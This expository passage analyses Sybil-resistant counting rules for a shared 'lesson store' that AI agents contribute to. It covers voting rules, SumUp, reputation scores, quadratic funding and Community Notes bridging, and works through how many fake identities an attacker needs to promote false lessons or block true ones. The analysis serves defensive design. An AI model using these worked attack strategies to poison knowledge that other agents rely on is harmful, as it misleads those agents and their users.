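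The twelve confirmations of the timeout lesson lose value in the same way when the lesson is shared outside the company. In Wilson's example, an agent removes the service's name and generalizes the lesson to say that internal services may need three times their documented timeout during busy periods. The twelve agents had confirmed a fact about one service at one company, and none had tested the general claim.

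## Can a counting rule make extra identities worthless?

One owner can create many accounts or many companies. An operator could look for a counting rule under which a second identity gains its owner nothing, instead of finding out who is behind each identity. Such rules exist, but an operator who uses one also learns very little from honest contributors.

### Voting rules that give no gain from false names

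A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which rules have this property if they must also ignore voters' names, treat all options alike and never make anyone better off by not voting. For two options, the most responsive of these rules is simple. If every vote favours the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, a coin flip decides. (The other rules in Conitzer's class ignore the votes some of the time and choose at random.)

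*Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) points out that this rule flips a coin even when 100 people vote one way and one person votes the other. Let P(x, y) be the chance that option A wins with x votes for A and y votes for B. Under the paper's conditions, someone who has already voted for A must not gain by voting for A again, so P cannot rise as x increases from 1. A vote for A must also never hurt A, so P cannot fall. P therefore stays the same as x increases from 1, and by the same argument as y increases from 1. So whenever each option has at least one vote, P(x, y) equals P(1, 1), which must be one half because the rule treats the options equally.

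A lesson store doesn't have to treat promotion and rejection alike. It could set P(1, 1) to zero, so that a lesson gets promoted if at least one contributor confirms it and nobody objects. A second identity is still worthless under this rule, by the same argument.

Unfortunately, a single account can now block any true lesson, or promote a false one about an interface that no honest agent is using that week. PerMIT avoids the veto by sending disputes to a panel, but the panel counts votes, so extra identities become useful again.

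### What if each extra vote costs something?

Wagman and Conitzer found a better rule for voters who have to pay for additional votes. Let *c* be the cost of one extra vote, as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If A has at least as many votes as B, and B has at least one, then A wins with probability:

1/2 + c × (votes for A − votes for B), up to a maximum of 1

Each extra vote costs *c* and raises the chance of winning by at most *c*, so buying one is never profitable. As the number of voters grows, close results become rarer, and the probability that this rule picks the honest majority's choice approaches 1.

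But supporters of the same option may share the cost of extra votes. Suppose *c* is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. If both supporters of A buy another vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each of them gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. To prevent this, the rule has to reduce the effect of an extra vote as the group that could share its cost gets larger. Going from *k* votes to *k* + 1 can then raise an option's chance by at most c/k.

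| Votes for and against | Chance of winning if voters pay alone | Chance if supporters can share costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 to 1 | 80% | 72.5% |
| 5 to 1 | 100% | 81% |
| 60 to 40 | 100% | 56% |
| 600 to 400 | 100% | 56% |

When a coalition shares costs, a larger crowd no longer helps. A vendor that pays its resellers to confirm a lesson forms such a coalition, so the less responsive rule is probably the relevant one for a lesson store.

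Even the more responsive rule depends on *c* being reasonably large. The vendor from the previous section expects $50,000 in sales from a biased lesson. At 26 cents for an American phone check, *c* is 0.0000052, and a true lesson needs a lead of about 96,000 votes to be certain of winning. At $100 per organization, the lead it needs falls to 250 votes, which is still far more than most lessons will ever get.

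### Why does a reputation score need a trusted starting point?

An operator could instead weight each contributor's votes by a reputation score based on who trusts whom. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of such scores cannot resist Sybils.

The theorem concerns *symmetric* reputation functions, which compute scores only from the pattern of trust links, so swapping two contributors' names swaps their scores and changes nothing else. Many natural scores are symmetric, including the number of people who trust someone and PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links between them.

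In the proof, the attacker copies the whole network. Suppose Ana has the highest reputation in a store of 1,000 people. The attacker creates 1,000 Sybils and gives them the same links to one another that the real contributors have. One Sybil now has the same position in the copy that Ana has in the original. A symmetric function has to give both the same score, even though no honest person trusts any of the Sybils, so the attacker controls an identity with a reputation as high as anyone's.

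To break the tie, the operator can choose a starting account, such as its own, and compute every score from there. An attacker can copy that account's links, but the scores are still computed from the original. One such score gives each trust link a capacity and measures the maximum flow from the starting account to each contributor. Any flow to a Sybil must pass through the links that honest people gave the attacker, so no Sybil can score higher than the total capacity of those links.

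Maximum flow still isn't enough for voting. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that it stops any one Sybil from outscoring the attacker, but doesn't stop the Sybils' total from growing. If the attacker's links carry a flow of 3, each of 41 Sybils can have a score of 3, and a store that added up the scores of everyone who confirmed a lesson would give them 123. The counting rule needs to make the Sybils share one flow, so that their total can't exceed 3.

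### How SumUp limits false votes

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that makes extra identities share limited voting capacity. A trusted *vote collector* gathers the votes on each item through a network of trust links. Each vote uses one unit of capacity on every link it crosses, so votes that arrive through the same link compete for its capacity.

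If every link had a capacity of one, the collector could receive at most one vote through each of its own links. SumUp therefore uses tickets to give more capacity to links near the collector. The collector divides the tickets evenly among its links. Each person who receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among their links to people further from the collector. A link's capacity is the number of tickets sent along it plus one, except that the capacity of the collector's own links is just the number of tickets.

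Suppose the collector trusts Ana and Ben, Ana trusts Carla and Dev, and Ben trusts Eva and Finn. The collector gives Ana and Ben three tickets each. They each keep one and pass one to each person they trust. Finn then gets fooled into trusting an attacker who has 41 Sybils.

Finn has no tickets left to pass on, so the link to the attacker has a capacity of one. All 41 Sybils confirm a false lesson, but only one of their votes reaches the collector, and only one would if there were 41,000 Sybils. If Ana, Carla, Dev and Eva object, all four votes reach the collector, and the lesson loses by four to one.

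The attacker's position matters much more than the number of Sybils:

| Who trusts the attacker | Tickets on that link | False votes that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Finn | 0 | 1 |
| Ben, who trusts the attacker instead of Finn | 1 | 2 |
| The collector, which trusts the attacker instead of Ben | 3 | 3 |

In a large network, a randomly placed attacker is unlikely to be near the collector. Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on the social networks of YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial network of three million people, adding 100 links from honest users to attackers. SumUp collected an average of about one false vote per added link, even when a tenth of honest users voted. It also collected more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted, as is usual for any one item.

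An unlucky collector does much worse. In one test, the attacker held one of the collector's four links and cast 800 votes against 400 honest voters. SumUp lets the collector report false votes, and then reduces the capacity of every link on the path those votes took. After one report, the attacker's 800 votes fell to 97. However, the collector has to know that the votes were false, which is often impossible in a lesson store.

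### What if trust links are cheap?

SumUp assumes that links are hard to get, because people form them with others they know offline. If that is true, an attacker with three links gets about three votes, however many accounts it opens. Even then, extra identities are not quite worthless, because an honest person with three incoming links casts one vote but could cast about three by adding two Sybils.

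If links are cheap, an attacker can still get false votes past SumUp by buying links. Suppose people would vouch for a stranger for ten cents. Then 41 links would cost $4.10 and bring roughly 41 false votes on every lesson in the store. SumUp ignores all but three links into any one identity, but the attacker can spread the 41 links over 14 identities.

Agents may make links even easier for an attacker to get. An agent allowed to vouch for others might vouch for any contributor who had once sent it a useful lesson, and an attacker can send useful lessons to thousands of agents. Links between the people or companies responsible for the agents would probably be harder to get, but many contributors to a public store would have none.

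A trust network also excludes honest people who don't know anyone. Tran and colleagues applied SumUp to Digg, a news site where readers voted on articles, using its "follow" links and its founder as the collector. Only about 15% of users belonged to the well-connected part of the network, although they cast 88% of the votes. The researchers treated it as a possible sign of attack when SumUp could collect few of an article's votes. They checked samples of 30 such articles by hand and found no obvious attack in 10 to 15 of them. In a lesson store, an honest developer at a small company abroad could look the same as a Sybil.

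### Can a track record replace trust links?

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes a set of rules for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, which is close to a lesson store. A new entry goes in if nobody objects within a few hours. If somebody does, reviewers may discuss the entry and then vote, with three protections:

- Newcomers have the lowest voting weight and can't review until they have built up a record.
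- Votes stay hidden until voting closes, so that reviewers can't copy one another.
- Reviewers with better records have more weight.

Johnson tested the voting part in a simulation with 100 agents of seven types, including honest agents, lazy ones that approved everything, malicious ones and "sycophants" that copied the reviewer with the highest reputation. In the moderate adversity setting, 40% of the agents were honest and 10% were malicious. In the stress setting, the figures were 25% and 20%. Five reviewers voted on each entry, and Johnson measured precision, the share of accepted entries that were good.

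| Rules | Moderate adversity | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of rules | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Without hidden votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Without deliberation | 0.825 | 0.803 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |

The full rules beat a majority vote in both settings, and by a wider margin under stress. Hiding votes helped the most and is easy to do. Deliberation made almost no difference, though the simulation modeled it only as a small gain in accuracy for participants. Almost a fifth of the accepted entries were still below standard.

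None of this tests a Sybil attack, because the simulation had a fixed population and no one could add identities. Johnson leaves coordinated Sybils to future work. The malicious agents did not share a controller, and hidden votes would do little against a group that had one, because the controller already knows how its accounts will vote.

Johnson does analyse Sybils on paper. If each newcomer has weight *w*, then *m* new identities have a combined weight of at most *m* × *w*. This limits each identity but not the attacker, and Johnson acknowledges that enough cheap identities could outweigh the trusted agents. With a newcomer weight of 0.1, for example, 46 Sybils would outvote five trusted agents with a weight of 0.9 each. (It is unclear whether newcomers could vote at all, since the design gives them a weight but no right to review.)

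Part of an agent's weight comes from EigenTrust, a method that spreads trust outwards from selected agents. I think Tran and colleagues are right, and Johnson wrong, that Sybils can still raise an agent's trust under EigenTrust. The method resembles a random walk along trust links, with a fixed chance ε at each step of jumping back to one of the selected agents. If Sybils link only to one another, a walk that reaches them stays until the next jump, for 1/ε steps on average. With ε at 0.15, they can multiply the trust that reaches them by up to about 6.7. Adding more Sybils doesn't raise this limit, but the first few can still increase trust substantially.

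### Reputation that an attacker builds first and spends later

The other part of an agent's weight is its own record. Johnson uses the formula:

reputation = α / (α + β)

α and β both start at 1. A vote that agrees with the final decision adds 1 to α, and one that disagrees adds 1 to β. A newcomer therefore starts at 0.5, and an account that casts 20 votes on the winning side reaches 21/22, or 0.95.

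The attacker can then support false lessons. One losing vote reduces the account's reputation to 21/23, or 0.91, and five reduce it to 0.78. The reputation falls back to 0.5 only after 20 losing votes, so each earlier honest vote offsets one dishonest vote. If the false lesson wins, the account's reputation rises instead, and the honest agents who voted against it lose some of theirs. On an obscure topic with few reviewers, a group of Sybils could gain reputation by outvoting the agents who are right.

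Waiting doesn't reduce the score either. Johnson shrinks α and β over time to give old evidence less weight, but both shrink at the same rate, so the score stays at 0.95. At the simulation's rate, one losing vote after 100 inactive rounds would lower the score to 0.85 instead of 0.91. The inactive account is easier to discredit, but it still casts its first false vote with its full reputation.

Johnson's rules also heavily penalize everyone who approved an entry that is later removed in a dispute. This is a better deterrent, because an attacker could lose a long record over one lesson. But somebody has to notice the false lesson first, and an attacker who expects to make $50,000 from it may not mind losing the accounts.

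In the simulation, 5% or 10% of the agents were an "adaptive" type that built trust and then exploited it. The protocol performed reasonably well against them, but they acted separately. Someone controlling 41 such accounts could keep them all honest for months and then exploit their reputations at the same time.

### Discounting supporters who usually agree

Another approach gives less weight to supporters who often support the same things. It has a precedent in *quadratic funding*, a method for dividing public money among projects that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018. If contributors give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives:

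(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, and a common fund pays the difference between this and what the contributors gave. The formula is meant to favour projects with broad support. One person who gives $100 attracts no subsidy, while 100 people who give $1 each attract $9,900. One person who splits $100 across 100 accounts can attract the same $9,900, so the method depends heavily on a check such as a personhood credential.

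Multiplying out the square shows that the subsidy is a sum over pairs of contributors, with each pair adding 2√(cᵢcⱼ). Buterin later proposed a *pairwise-bounded* version, which multiplies each pair's term by:

M / (M + Sᵢⱼ)

Here Sᵢⱼ is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all projects that both people have supported, and M is a constant. The more often two people support the same projects, the less their agreement counts.

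A lesson store could use the same idea without money. Each pair of accounts that confirm a lesson would add M / (M + a) to the lesson's score, where *a* is the number of lessons both accounts have confirmed, including this one. The table uses M = 5.

| Who confirms the lesson | Pairs | Lessons each pair shares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strangers | 10 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Five colleagues who do similar work | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
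| 41 Sybils that confirm 2,000 lessons | 820 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| 41 Sybils that confirm one lesson | 820 | 1 | 683 |

The rule works well against an attacker who uses every account on every lesson, but it does nothing against one who wants to promote a single lesson, because the accounts have no history of agreeing. It also penalizes the five honest colleagues as much as the 41 mass-produced Sybils, even if the colleagues agree because they use the same software and are repeatedly right about it. FoolsGold likewise penalizes honest clients that hold similar data.

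An attacker can also rotate its accounts so that no two confirm more than one lesson together. To match five strangers, it needs only five accounts per lesson, which use up ten pairs. Its 41 accounts form 820 pairs, enough for 82 false lessons, and mathematicians have shown that such an arrangement exists for these numbers. Each account would confirm just ten lessons, which looks like ordinary behaviour.

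The formula limits how much a fixed group can add. Each pair can add at most M across all lessons, so *n* accounts can add at most M × n(n − 1)/2. But this limit grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts. With M = 5, ten accounts can add at most 225 and twenty can add at most 950, so doubling the number of identities more than quadruples the limit.

### Requiring agreement across a divide

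Community Notes, the system that adds context to misleading posts on X, rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Users rate proposed notes as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), with a middle option. In its basic published form, the algorithm predicts each rating as:

rating = μ + (rater's leniency) + (note's helpfulness) + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant μ is an overall average. The algorithm works out all the other values from the ratings. If two groups keep disagreeing, it gives them viewpoints of opposite sign, without anyone labeling raters as left or right. X shows a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40.

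The algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint when it can. It looks for values that predict the ratings closely but penalizes large ones, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint. Suppose that μ is 0.5, that raters have viewpoints of +1 or −1 and no particular leniency, and that the penalties only decide between values that fit the ratings equally well. A note that both sides approve gets a helpfulness of 0.5, and X shows it. If only one side has rated the note and all of them approved, its helpfulness and viewpoint must add up to 0.5. The split with the smallest total penalty is 0.42 for viewpoint and 0.08 for helpfulness, so X doesn't show the note, however many people on that side approve.

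This is a strong defence against a crowd of identical accounts, but an attacker can put accounts on both sides, because an account's viewpoint depends only on how it has rated other notes. Half of the attacker's accounts could copy one group's ratings for a few weeks while the rest copy the other group's, and then all of them could approve the same false note.

Blocking a note takes fewer accounts. In the simplified example, ten honest raters on each side approve a good note, which gives it a helpfulness of 0.5. If three false accounts on one side reject it, its helpfulness falls to about 0.385 and the note disappears. Under a majority vote, the attacker would need 20 accounts to force a tie.

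For a lesson store, the greater difficulty may be that honest agents often disagree for good reasons. Suppose agents using a new version of Stripe's library confirm a lesson, while those using the old version object. Both groups are reporting correctly, and the lesson is useful to half of the store's users, but a bridging rule would reject it as one-sided. The rule would also hold back any lesson that only payment developers use, because nobody from another group would test it.

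Johnson replayed 1,670 Community Notes decisions with 202,315 ratings. The reputation-weighted rules matched X's decision in 98.9% of cases and a simple majority in 99.1%. This suggests that bridging seldom changes the result, but the sample included only notes that X had classified as helpful or unhelpful, and a bridging rule and a majority are most likely to differ on notes without a settled status.

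### Why a softened count invites splitting

An operator who finds one voice per organization too harsh might count additional accounts but give each one less weight than the last. Under a square-root rule, an organization with *n* accounts gets a weight of √n, so 100 accounts have a weight of 10.

If the same 100 accounts pose as 100 organizations, each weighs 1 and the total is 100. Splitting into fewer groups also pays:

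| Organizations | Accounts in each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 |
| 25 | 4 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

No other curve avoids this. If each further account in a group adds less weight than the one before, two small groups always weigh more than one large group of the same total size. If each further account adds more, separate parties gain by pretending to be one. Splitting and merging make no difference only when every account adds the same amount, and then the store is just counting accounts. So an operator who wants to discount accounts within a group has to know which accounts really belong together.

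Counting each organization as one voice rewards splitting even more, since splitting raises the weight of the 100 accounts from 1 to 100. The square-root rule rewards splitting less, but it lets an attacker gain weight by filling a few real companies with cheap accounts. Suppose an organization costs $100, an account costs 26 cents, and the attacker wants a weight of 41. With one voice per organization, the attacker has to register 41 companies for $4,100. Under the square-root rule, two companies and 841 accounts are enough, and they cost about $419.
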